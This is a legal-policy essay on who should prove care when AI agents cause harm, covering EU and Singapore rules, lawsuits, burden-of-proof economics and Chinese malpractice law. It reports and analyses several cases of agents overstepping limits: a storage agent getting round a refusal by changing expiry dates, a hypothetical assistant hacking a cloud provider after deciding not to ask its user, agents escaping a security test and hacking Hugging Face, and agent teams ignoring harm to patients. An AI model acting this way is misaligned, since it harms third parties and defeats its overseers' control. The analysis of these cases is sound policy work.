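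### The AI Act and Singapore's framework

The AI Act divides oversight of high-risk systems between provider and deployer. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. The European Commission's text of Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

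Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when an agent behaves unusually. It also recommends training the approvers, auditing regularly whether their oversight works, and backing them up with automatic alerts. In May, IMDA added measures that an auditor can use, including how often people override the agent and how long they take to respond.

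| What the deployer claims | Best evidence | AI Act, high-risk systems | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person was assigned | Rota, training records, written authority | Article 26 requires it | Allocate responsibility and train approvers |
| The person could intervene | Timed stop drills, tests of the "reject" button | Article 14 requires override and a safe stop | Approval before irreversible actions; refusal by default if the approval system fails (May version) |
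| The person would have caught the error | Planted errors, with workload and response times | Awareness of automation bias, but no measured performance | Regular audits; override rates and response times (May version) |

The AI Act is weakest on automation bias, where deployers most need help. A provider can make an overseer aware of the bias with a paragraph in the manual, but the overseer may still approve an agent's actions without checking them. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the bias between providers and deployers, and how hard a duty of awareness is to enforce.

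The storage agent is probably outside both articles. Its deployer must still support its staff's AI literacy, under the wording the EU adopted in July 2026. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), deployers need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

Singapore's framework comes closer to what a court would want to know, but it is guidance and sets no minimum standard. Its advice to keep approval requests short needs care, because the shortest display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment was the quickest but by far the worst. A short request can still include the one earlier step that makes the action wrong.

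### If human review would have made things worse

Suppose the firm had used an automated check instead of human approval. The check examined each of the agent's actions but missed the deletion. The customer argues that the firm should have required human approval, and the firm replies that human review would have made matters worse.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while the testers blocked 13.6%. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This second comparison is weaker evidence because users chose which mode to use, and may have done so to suit the task.

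A court should be open to this argument. A precaution that increases the risk is not a step to prevent harm, so the law should not require it. But the firm has to prove, using the right comparison, that the precaution increases the risk.

These figures compare a person with a machine, but the customer can ask why the firm didn't use both. The testers blocked six commands that the automated check allowed, so if every command had needed approval from both, the two together would have stopped 943 (89.6%). On this evidence, human review adds almost nothing to the automated check, but does no harm. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the automated check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, not six. Commands that got past one tended to get past the other, so a safety case that multiplies the two failure rates will underestimate how often both fail.

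The firm must also compare its automated check with the best human review it could reasonably have had. Results from testers who approve their sixtieth request without scrutiny are weak evidence of how well an employee would review three deletion requests a week, each shown beside the original instruction. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused about 76% of unsafe requests with the best display. The firm could plant errors in the requests its own staff review to see how they compare.

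Anthropic's own engineers don't go as far as the firm does, either. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, and advises against substituting it for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The August announcement gives similar advice about important changes to live systems, and permanently deleting a customer's archive is surely such a change. The firm would do better to have a person review deletions and use the automated check for everything else, especially as Anthropic has stopped charging many Claude Code users for it.

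A firm can more easily justify letting an agent act without prior approval when delay is dangerous. Suppose a bank's agent freezes an account within two seconds of detecting a theft, while a reviewer would take 20 minutes and the thief needs five to steal the money. Requiring approval first would cost customers money, and the bank could prove this from its own records. The bank would still need someone to review each freeze soon afterwards and release the accounts of innocent customers. Article 14 does not rule this out, even for high-risk systems, because it requires that people can reverse a system's actions, not that they approve each one beforehand.

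## Who must prove what when several parties share control

The logistics firm can plant errors in its approval queue and time its own stop drills, but it cannot find out how the developer trained the model it rents. If the law makes the firm prove things that only the developer knows, the firm has the same problem the customer had before the burden was reversed.

The table shows what each party controls and what it could prove about the night of 15 June, when the storage system refused the agent's request and the agent got round the refusal by changing expiry dates.

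| Party | Controls | Could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing, the model's general behaviour, updates | Whether the agent had got round refusals in tests, and what customers were told about it |
| Deployer (the firm) | The task, the permissions, the supervision | Which permissions the agent had, who had read the supplier's warning, whether the approval step worked |
| User (the employee) | The instruction | What they asked for |

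The firm normally answers for its employee's instruction as well. The storage supplier also matters, because the flaw was in its software. An annex to IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore, distinguishes nine kinds of party, including suppliers of tools and companies that run the software coordinating an agent's steps.

### What the deployer cannot know

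Which steps were feasible depends partly on what the firm knew or could reasonably have found out, and the firm can prove much of that from its own emails, without the developer's help. If the developer had found in testing that the agent got round refusals in 4% of runs but told nobody, the firm only has to show that it read what the developer did publish.

The burden is harder for the firm to meet when the customer names a precaution whose effect depends on the model. Suppose the firm left the agent's "cautious mode" off, and the customer argues that it would have prevented the deletion. The firm may suspect that the mode would have made no difference, but only the developer can run the same model a thousand times in both modes, and it may already have withdrawn that version. If the firm bears the burden of proof, it could lose €400,000 because of uncertainty about somebody else's product.

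### Workday and the employers' settings

An American lawsuit shows how evidence can be divided between a developer and its customers. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using screening tools from Workday, a maker of personnel software, and they all rejected him. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination.

In July 2024 a federal court in California held that Workday could be liable as its customers' "agent", according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of a person or company that acts on another's behalf. The law firm Proskauer explains that the court wanted to close a gap that would let employers delegate discrimination to software whose maker would escape liability. A spreadsheet vendor is not an agent in this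 sense, even if an employer uses the spreadsheet to filter out every applicant over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, follows the case from there. In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective claim, but only if their applications went through AI features that an employer had switched on. The paper treats screening on criteria the employer chose as the employer's own act, which is close to the line between a developer's control and a deployer's.

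The division of control between Workday and the employers who use its tools also makes the evidence hard to assemble. In 2026 the court refused to make Workday hand over the employers' applicant data, because the employers own it and keep it in accounts that Workday may not freely enter. The court also held that Workday's bias tests of one tool were privileged, since its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. An applicant who sues Workday therefore lacks the employers' data, and an employer defending its own decisions cannot count on seeing Workday's tests. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate. In March 2027 it will consider whether the case can go ahead as a full class action.

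### Three ways to divide the burden

California's Supreme Court addressed shared control in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A patient had his appendix removed under anaesthetic and woke with an injured shoulder. He could not say which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The court required everyone who had been in charge of him to explain their conduct. At the new trial, they all testified that they had seen nothing go wrong, and the judge held all of them liable, almost certainly including some who had not been careless.

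A law on AI agents could avoid that result by making each party prove care only in what it controls. The firm would have to prove care in permissions and supervision, and the developer in training, testing and warnings. The table compares how three versions of this rule would apply to the €400,000 loss.

| Who proves its care | Separate burdens, separate shares | Joint liability for everyone | Joint liability only for those who fail |
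|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Customer bears the loss | Customer bears the loss | Customer bears the loss |
| Only the firm | Developer pays | Customer can collect from either | Developer pays |
| Only the developer | Firm pays | Customer can collect from either | Firm pays |
| Neither | Each pays €200,000 | Customer can collect it all from either | Customer can collect it all from either |

Joint liability protects the customer if one party is bankrupt. A party that pays more than its share can sue the other for the difference, which lawyers call recourse. But if the ordinary burden of proof applies to that lawsuit, the deploying firm has to prove the developer was careless without seeing the developer's files. The developer should therefore still have to prove it was careful when the firm sues it.

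The last column seems the fairest. A firm that has proved its care should not have to pay because its supplier kept poor records. If two parties both failed, the customer should not lose half its money because one of them went bankrupt.

None of these versions resolves the question about cautious mode. To resolve it, the firm needs a right to the developer's evidence, even if nobody has sued the developer. This right should cover the model version, relevant test results and known failures, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses to provide the evidence or kept none, the court should place the burden of proving cautious mode's effect on the developer. However, a right to evidence is a poor substitute for the developer's own burden of proof, because the firm can't obtain results from tests the developer never ran.

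### Alice's assistant

The Singapore paper includes a hypothetical case in which everyone appears to have behaved sensibly. IMDA based the paper on discussions among more than 20 members of the legal community, including people from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

Alice uses an AI agent made by Company Y as a personal assistant. She gives it a link to a document that holds her phone number and card details and is stored by a cloud company, Z. With every task, she tells the agent to ask before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get the document. Z suffers more downtime and loses money. The agent also exposes other people's documents, and some of those people lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning, the agent notes that it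 would normally have asked Alice, but that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

**Negligence.** Z and the other victims would have to get past several obstacles:

- *Duty.* Y had no close relationship with the victims, and a duty to protect them might amount to a duty to the whole world.
- *Breach.* Alice gave a sensible instruction. The supplier of the browser tool can say that its tool worked properly. Y and the model's developer should have tested for illegal behaviour and disclosed what they found, but it is unclear how much testing is enough.
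- *Causation.* The agent's reasoning suggests that it would have overridden a better-worded instruction too, though such reasoning is not always a faithful account.
- *Remoteness.* The victims can recover only for a kind of harm that was reasonably foreseeable, and hacking is a strange escalation from booking a class.

The working group thought it possible that every party had taken reasonable care. The victims would then bear their own losses.

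The group considered making the developer, Y and any deployer share strict liability. Victims could claim from any of them, and they would then divide the compensation according to how much control each had. Alternatively, the law could name one party to pay first. Supporters liked that this would spare victims a long technical dispute. Critics feared open-ended claims and pointed out that companies that had invested in safeguards would be treated no better than those that had not.

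One compromise was to limit liability by distance from the agent, counted in "hops". If Z, a cloud company, is one hop away and the identity-theft victims whose documents it stored are two hops away, a one-hop limit would compensate Z but not the victims. That seems the wrong way round, since Z can insure itself far more easily than they can.

The group mentioned presumptions as an alternative to strict liability and recommended further study, but did not endorse any. The law firm Hogan Lovells summarises the idea as shifting the burden of proof. The paper is more tentative, and refers both to "legal or evidential presumptions" and to shifting evidential burdens. The difference between legal and evidential burdens matters to Z, because only a legal burden would make Y lose if its test results were inconclusive.

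Courts usually ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the way it came about. In IMDA's example, a trading agent steals from other users' accounts. Its deployer may not have foreseen theft, but could foresee that it might cause financial loss. Some members went further and argued that anyone who uses an agent has foreseen that it may behave unexpectedly, since everyone knows agents do.

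That argument goes too far, because it makes every loss foreseeable and so turns negligence into strict liability. Others in the group saw this problem and wanted a defined type of harm. For truly unforeseeable harm, the paper leaves the choice to policymakers and suggests factors to consider, including what the parties disclosed, who benefits from the agent, who has insurance and whether it was reasonable to rely on the agent. Under the proposal for AI agents, a deployer would still have to prove that it had taken general precautions, such as limiting what the agent could access. If it had, the victim would bear the loss.

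### Moving liability towards the developer

Under the *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 US Senate bill, a claimant can win by proving that the developer was careless, broke an express warranty or supplied an unreasonably dangerous, defective system. A developer cannot defeat a claim based on such a defect by showing that it took care. The bill barely addresses careless deployers. A deployer is liable as if it were the developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Using the system as its developer intended counts as neither.

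The developer of a storage agent expects the firms that use it to let it change expiry dates, so the logistics firm would probably escape liability under the bill, even though its administrator had read the supplier's warning. The customer might have no claim under the bill anyway, because the bill lets individuals and attorneys general sue but does not mention companies. Stronger state laws would still apply.

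If the developer is bankrupt, outside the reach of American courts or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, the bill lets a court hold the deployer liable to the same extent as the developer. The claimant still has to prove the case, but the deployer must defend a design it may know nothing about. The deployer can seek reimbursement from the developer, but this is worth little if the developer has no money. Another provision helps deployers more by stopping developers from unreasonably limiting their own liability by contract.

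*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, proposes moving liability towards developers as agents become more autonomous. It sorts agents into five levels of autonomy. Users would be mostly liable for agents at the lower levels, which do narrow tasks under supervision, while developers would bear more of the liability at the top. The proposal is based on British law on self-driving cars, which protects the person in the car from liability while the car drives itself. Under that law, an insurer compensates the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible.

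The comparison has a weakness. A car's manufacturer decides how autonomous the car is and a regulator must authorise it, whereas an agent's deployer often chooses the level of autonomy itself. If the logistics firm switched off human approval, its agent would become more autonomous, and on a simple reading the firm would become less liable. Interface recognises this danger and says that users should still have to take care in choosing and overseeing an agent. It would be simpler to ask who made each choice. The developer would answer for offering a mode without approval, and the firm for switching it on.

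### Who deploys an agent during a test?

No customer had put OpenAI's agents to work when they escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, because it ran the agents for its own purposes and set their task and access. The AI LEAD Act's definition of a deployer would cover OpenAI, because it includes developers that use their own systems commercially. But the EU's AI Act generally does not apply to testing before release. A law that reversed the burden of proof should state that testing counts as deployment. Otherwise developers would escape the burden when they are most likely to have safeguards switched off.

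Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, disputes headlines that said the agent had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. The incident still falls under the proposal because, although OpenAI's researchers chose the goal, nobody chose Hugging Face as a target. But Woodward's point makes the harm look more foreseeable, since researchers who measure how well an agent hacks can expect it to cause harm by hacking if it gets out.

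A public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in California in September. The nonprofit alleges that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Days later, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic had warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

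The case for a reverse burden is unusually strong here because one company controlled the training, the permissions and the design of the test, so it could not blame a supplier for missing evidence. The burden is harder to divide when an outside laboratory tests a developer's model. The laboratory would have to prove that it isolated the test properly, and the developer would have to prove that it disclosed what it knew about the model's attempts to escape.

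### A private person's agent

Alice sets her assistant's task and permissions, so she is a deployer under the definition used here. The working group considered calling her a deployer but decided on "user". The EU's AI Act also leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, but the AI LEAD Act expressly includes them. If Y went bankrupt, the identity-theft victims could ask a court to hold Alice liable in Y's place.

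Alice could prove what she told the agent if Y saved her instructions. She has no engineers to test the agent and no employee to watch it at midnight. The working group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user" and doubted that such a person should have to monitor an agent constantly.

Evidence also costs Alice much more than it costs Y. Suppose the assistant is worth €200 a year to her, and keeping proper records herself would cost €300. She would stop using it. If Y spent €500,000 a year on record-keeping for 100,000 users, it would cost €5 per user.

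Exempting private people altogether would go too far, because the person who left the MJ Rathbun agent running for six days after it attacked Scott Shambaugh may well have been a private individual. A better rule would give private deployers only an evidential burden. Alice would have to produce her instructions and settings, and a claimant would then have to prove that she was careless. Y would have the legal burden for the parts it designed, such as the default permissions and the approval step.

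Small businesses should keep the full burden of proof, because a customer loses the same €400,000 whether a large firm or a two-person firm held its records, and because the small firm chose to use the agent for profit. But a small firm should be able to use the developer's built-in logs as evidence, so that it does not need its own logging system.

### When two firms' agents deal with each other

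In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's courts decided a dispute involving two firms' trading programs. Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, had failed to update some security credentials, which cut its software off from outside market prices. B2C2's program then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to undo the trades, arguing that B2C2 had known they were a mistake.

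The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the program, found no knowledge of any mistake, and held the trades binding. The dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader who saw the trades would have recognised an error. The majority's test worked because the programs in that case followed fixed rules. An AI agent may make an offer that no programmer ever considered, and its deployer could then keep any windfall because no person knew of a mistake. The dissenting judge's test handles such offers better, though IMDA warns that it makes contracts less certain.

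Negligence claims raise a different problem when the customer also has an agent. Suppose the customer's agent tells the logistics firm's agent to "clear out last year's files", and the firm's agent deletes records the customer needed. If only the firm has to prove it took care, the result depends on which side happened to suffer the loss. The customer also needs less help with proof, since its own log contains half of the conversation.

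Each deployer should therefore have to prove that it took care with its own agent. If only the firm fails to prove this, it pays the full €400,000. If both the firm and the customer fail, the court could halve the compensation to €200,000. If the firm succeeds, it pays nothing. An outsider harmed by the exchange, such as a person whose medical file was among the records, should be able to collect full compensation from either deployer that cannot prove it took care.

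### Agents working in teams

A firm may also run many agents that divide a task. *Operational Agency* gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a market report. The agent then creates several more agents, which copy protected material. The user never asked for those agents and may not know they exist.

Teams can be less safe than their members. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. That alone would cost

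(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

per patient. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between safety and cost.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team of agents, one manager and eight programmers, than for a single agent. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A deployer therefore cannot use tests of one agent, or even tests of the same team on another task, to predict how a team will behave.

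Much of the sepsis gap came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or notice that it would harm patients. When they did notice, they were more likely to ignore the problem or treat it as somebody else's. Across the models, a single agent did 24 points better than a team, but the difference fell to four points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The link between these steps and the gap was weaker on the news task.

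Making agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did giving them a group chat. The best results came from naming one agent as safety lead, with power to change any part of the program, and having the manager write a safety document for the whole team. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks designed to set safety against business goals, so other teams may have smaller gaps.

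A record of agents approving one another's work would be a weak defense for a deployer that assembled its own team of agents. The deployer should have to prove that it tested the whole team on the actual task, and that some agent or person had the job of checking the final result and the power to stop it. Naming a safety lead takes little effort, so a deployer that didn't name one would need a good reason. If the product creates extra agents automatically, as in the market-report example, the developer controls how they divide the work and should have to prove that it tested the arrangement. The deployer would still be responsible for what it let the agents access.

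## The argument for reversing the burden, premise by premise

The argument for making deployers prove their care has five premises:

1. The deployer holds the evidence of how carefully it used the agent.
2. The deployer controls the risk.
3. Claimants therefore lose cases they should win.
4. A careful deployer can prove its care at a tolerable cost.
5. No milder rule does as well.

A critic could agree that claimants lose too often but still reject the reversal on the grounds that proof costs too much or that a duty to disclose evidence would be enough. The premises also concern only proof, so a legislature that also wants to require "every feasible step" needs a separate argument for that requirement. In the figures below, a careful deployer is one that met the legal standard, whatever that standard is.

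### The deployer holds the evidence

This is true of the logistics firm and its customer, at least for the choices the firm made itself, but the developer holds the evidence about the model.

But the premise may justify reversing the burden in too many cases, because nearly every defendant knows more about its own conduct than the claimant does. A driver knows whether she was looking at her phone, for example, but the cyclist she hit still has to prove that she was.

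A road accident usually leaves skid marks and witnesses, but an agent that deletes files inside a firm's storage account leaves little evidence outside that account. When goods are damaged in someone else's care, American courts already presume that the keeper was careless, because the keeper can find out what happened more easily than the owner can (Hay and Spier, 1997, *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*). A firm that stores a customer's records is in much the same position as the keeper. The premise is weaker for agents that act in public, such as MJ Rathbun, although its deployer's instructions were still hidden.

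### The deployer controls the risk

Control is a good reason to require someone to take care, but it is less obvious why it should decide who bears the burden of proof. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with software to avoid liability for mistakes. This supports treating AI agents and employees alike. But a claimant injured by a firm's employee normally has to prove that the employee was careless, so equal treatment would leave the burden on the claimant.

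A better reason to tie the burden of proof to control is that the deployer decides in advance what evidence will exist. The firm, unlike the customer, can switch on logging, date its risk assessment and test its approval step. If missing evidence counts against the firm, it has a reason to make sure that evidence exists.

### A thousand incidents

Suppose agents cause harm in 1,000 incidents. The deployer was at fault in 400 and careful in 600. The evidence correctly settles half the cases of each kind and leaves the rest open.

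If claimants bear the burden, they lose every open case, including 200 in which the deployer was at fault. If deployers bear it instead, 300 careful deployers pay damages. The table also shows the results if both sides can use good logs and those logs settle 90% of cases.

| Evidence | Burden on | Deserving victims who lose | Careful deployers who pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles 50% | Claimant | 200 | 0 |
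| Settles 50% | Deployer | 0 | 300 |
| Settles 90% | Claimant | 40 | 0 |
| Settles 90% | Deployer | 0 | 60 |

The third premise is true on these figures, because half the victims of careless deployers lose. But reversing the burden causes more mistakes than it corrects, because most of the deployers were careful. If *f* is the share of incidents in which the deployer was at fault and *s* is the share of cases that the evidence settles, courts wrongly decide *f*(1 − *s*) of all cases under the ordinary rule and (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*) under the reversed rule. The reversed rule leads to fewer mistakes only if *f* is above one half, and nobody knows *f* for AI agents. Better evidence reduces the mistakes by four-fifths under either rule.

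A supporter of the reversal can reply that this comparison assumes the evidence would stay the same, when careful firms would keep better logs if they had to prove their care. The realistic choice may therefore be between 200 victims who lose and 60 deployers who pay. On these numbers, the reversal makes fewer mistakes if careful deployers respond to it by proving their care in more than two-thirds of cases.

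### When one mistake is worse than the other

Let *V* be the harm done by turning away a deserving victim and *D* the harm done by making a careful deployer pay. If the evidence is the same under both rules, the reversal does less harm when 300*D* < 200*V*, or when *V* is more than 1.5 times *D*.

The person harmed by an agent is often less able to bear the loss than its deployer. A retired couple may never recover if a bank's agent sends their savings to a stranger, while the insured bank can absorb the loss. But if a sole trader's agent interrupts a multinational's website for an hour, the multinational can bear the loss more easily.

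In *Burden of Proof*, the economist Louis Kaplow (2011) examines how the rule changes behaviour before any accident. He explains that demanding less evidence against defendants deters more harm, but also discourages people from useful activities for which a court might wrongly hold them liable. *Burden of Proof* compares this with a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. The doctor should weigh how likely the illness is, how much treatment would help the sick, and how much it would harm the healthy.

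Reversing the burden would discourage the logistics firm only slightly from using its agent. With narrower permissions and human approval, the agent has a 0.5% chance each year of destroying records worth €400,000. If the firm could prove its care only half the time, the reversal would cost it an expected €1,000 a year in damages it should not owe. If it could prove its care nine times in ten, the expected cost would be €200 a year. The agent saves €30,000 a year, so the firm would keep using it.

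The agent causes an expected €2,000 of harm a year, so if €1,000 were enough to make the firm give it up, it was probably not worth running. As with strict liability, deterring firms from using agents does the most damage when the benefits go to people who don't pay for them. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, lists such benefits among the few features of AI that call for adjustments to ordinary liability law.

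### Who can prove it more cheaply

Hay and Spier ask which side can settle the issue at the lower cost. In their model, both sides know what the evidence shows and can present it. The side with the burden presents the evidence only when it is favourable, and the other side never needs to. The expected cost of putting the burden on the claimant is therefore the probability of fault times the claimant's cost of proof. The claimant should bear the burden if

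P(fault) × claimant's cost < P(care) × deployer's cost,

where both probabilities take the accident into account.

With 400 careless deployers and 600 careful ones, the burden should move to the deployer if proof costs the claimant more than 1.5 times what it costs the deployer. Suppose the claimant would spend €60,000 on experts and on searching the deployer's files, while the deployer could prove its care for €20,000. The expected cost of proof is €24,000 with the burden on the claimant and €12,000 with it on the deployer. A right to disclosure does not remove this difference, because the claimant may still have to read many files that contain nothing useful.

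Hay and Spier also explain why claimants usually bear the burden. If 90% of people obey the law and proof costs claimants 50% more than it costs defendants, the claimant should bear the burden unless carelessness makes an accident more than six times as likely. By that test, the burden should shift to deployers if careless deployers' agents wrongly delete records ten times as often as careful deployers' agents, but not if they do so three times as often.

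The model offers the proposal only limited support. Hay and Spier use "burden of proof" for the duty to produce evidence, which is closer to an evidential burden than a legal one. They also assume that the evidence is conclusive and available to both sides, which the victim of an AI agent cannot count on. Under that assumption, courts decide every case correctly whoever has the burden.

Under their assumptions, the burden does not affect how careful defendants are, provided the legal standard is efficient. This can change when evidence is scarce. Suppose the law requires only the cheapest of the firm's precautions, narrower permissions, which costs €3,000 a year and reduces the risk from 5% to 2%. The table shows how much expected liability the firm avoids each year by narrowing permissions.

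| Share of cases the evidence settles | Burden on claimant | Burden on deployer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | €10,000 | €16,000 |
| 10% | €2,000 | €12,800 |

When the evidence settles half the cases, the firm buys the precaution under either rule. When the evidence settles only a tenth of them, a firm that expects the customer to bear the burden saves €1,000 by skipping it. In that case, reversing the burden would make the firm more careful.

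Economists disagree about whether this holds generally. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, finds that when one party's conduct is in dispute, that party has the strongest incentive to behave well if the *other* party has the burden, which counts against the proposal. The table assumes that the burden doesn't change how many cases the evidence settles, but a careless firm that had to prove its care might spend money on documents that make it look careful. If the court believed them, carelessness would cost the firm less than the table suggests. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) also allows for parties who distort the evidence. It concludes that ordinary rules of proof can produce the right amount of care, and that when they don't, telling courts who has the burden can help.

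### What proof costs a careful deployer

The fourth premise is fairly safe for record-keeping, at least if developers build the logs into their products, but lawsuits are more expensive. Hay and Spier point out that a defendant with the burden will pay something to settle even a baseless claim, because proving that it took care costs money. If that proof costs the logistics firm €20,000, a customer with no case could ask for €15,000 to drop the claim.

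The customer would still have to prove its loss and the agent's part in it, which rules out purely invented claims. Courts can also make the loser pay the winner's costs, as English courts usually do. The objection is stronger where each side pays its own lawyers, as in most American cases.

Deployers might also respond to the reversal in ways that protect them in court without protecting anyone else. This problem is most familiar in medicine, which is a reasonable comparison because Herbosch thinks that tracing harm to an AI system is difficult in much the same way as showing what a medical treatment did to a patient.

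### China's hospitals, 2002 to 2010

In April 2002, China's Supreme People's Court reversed the burden of proof in ordinary civil claims against hospitals. A hospital then had to prove both that it was not at fault and that its treatment had not caused the harm, according to *Yangge Dance* (Wang and Oliphant, 2012). In July 2010, a new Tort Liability Law returned the burden of proving fault to patients, with some exceptions. The law did not specify who had to prove causation, but *Research on the burden of proof in medical care damage disputes* (Yun and Wang, 2025) says that patients now have to prove causation too.

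Patients had faced the same difficulty as the customer with the deleted records. China Medical News' *The power of the medical lobby in reversing China's medical negligence law* (2014) quotes research on hospitals that refused patients access to their own records, submitted false ones, and in extreme cases destroyed the originals and replaced them with fakes.

After the reversal, patients sued more. The court in Haidian, a district of Beijing, tried 89 medical disputes in 2003 and 160 in 2007, an increase of 80%. China Daily (2009) put the national figure at more than 10,000 lawsuits a year since 2002. Neither series includes the years before the change, and there were other reasons to sue:

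- **Compensation.** Patients could choose between ordinary civil claims and a separate system for "medical accidents". In Beijing in 2010, the most a patient could get was about 400,000 yuan in a civil claim but only about 100,000 under the accident system.
- **Expert reviewers.** Liebman (2013), writing in the *Columbia Law Review*, explains that panels of local doctors decided whether a medical accident had occurred. One study found that they saw an error in only 25 of 110 cases, although unpublished official figures put the share at about 60%. In civil claims, patients could often use other experts. Wang and Oliphant report that one such institution in Beijing found for the patient in more than 60% of cases.
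- **Medical bills.** Patients' own share of health spending rose from 20% in 1978 to 60% in 2001, so a failed treatment could also ruin a family financially.

The sources disagree about which rule reversed the burden. Liebman attributes the reversal to the 2002 medical-accident regulations, while Wang and Oliphant say patients always bore the burden under those regulations.

Studies of outcomes do not isolate the effect of the reversal either. *Claims, liabilities, injures and compensation payments of medical malpractice litigation cases* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2014) examined 1,086 cases that closed between 1998 and 2011. Patients received compensation in 76% of the 841 that ended in a judgment. *Records of medical malpractice litigation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) covers 13,620 cases that ended between 2010 and 2015. Of the patients with known outcomes, 67.9% received compensation.

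The eight-point drop may not be the effect of giving the burden back to patients, because the two studies used different databases and some of the later cases must have begun under the old rule. The number of cases in the second database rose from 75 in 2010 to 6,947 in 2014, probably because courts published many more judgments. Zhang (2014), in *医療過誤訴訟における過失の証明と認定（2）*, notes that scholars had hardly discussed whether court practice changed after April 2002 or whether proof became easier. A useful study would compare similar claims in the same courts before and after each change, with the same compensation rules and the same kind of expert.

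The end of the reversal does not show that it failed. A draft of the new law from December 2008 would have presumed causation in some cases, but legislators dropped the presumption in November 2009. Xi and Yang (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of the Reversal of the Burden of Proof*, conclude that the law did not include a full reversal because the medical profession lobbied successfully. China Medical News reports that the presidents of the two main associations were both former vice-ministers of health.

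### Defensive practice

Yang (2009), in *中国医疗损害责任制度改革*, argued that the heavier burden on Chinese hospitals had begun to produce defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests or avoid risky patients to protect themselves from lawsuits. Wang and Oliphant reply that there is no reliable evidence of this. They cite a survey of 487 clinicians in which 76% felt under psychological pressure and 42% said they were losing confidence. However, the questions covered the medical-accident regulations as a whole.

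Hu (2026), in *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage*, also blames heavier burdens of proof, but cites a 2021 survey in which 31% of doctors said they would avoid high-risk patients. By then patients had borne the burden of proving fault for more than ten years, so the reversal can't be the main explanation.

Surveys may exaggerate the problem of defensive medicine. *Collateral Victims of Defensive Medical Practice* cites a study in which 93% of 824 doctors in Pennsylvania admitted practising defensively. But according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *"Defensive Medicine" Persists After Malpractice Reform*, defensive practice did not change after Georgia, South Carolina and Texas made it harder to sue doctors. The researchers suggested that legal risk may motivate doctors less than doctors believe.

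Studies of what doctors actually do have mixed results:

- **China.** Kim and Li (2024) compared hospitals that lost lawsuits with hospitals that won them. HKUST IEMS's *Thought Leadership Brief #90*, which summarises their work, reports that MRI scans that found nothing wrong rose by 80.9% at the hospitals that lost, with no significant change at the winners.
- **Taiwan.** Doctors ordered more laboratory tests after court rulings made them feel more exposed, but did not change how often they performed caesareans, according to *Increased Perception of Malpractice Liability and the Practice of Defensive Medicine*.
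- **Italy.** Amaral-Garcia, Bertoli and Grembi found that more pressure from malpractice claims led to fewer caesareans. Bertoli and Grembi, in *Malpractice Risk and Medical Treatment Selection*, found that more predictable compensation raised the caesarean rate by 6.5 percentage points, with no significant effect on other health outcomes for mothers or babies.

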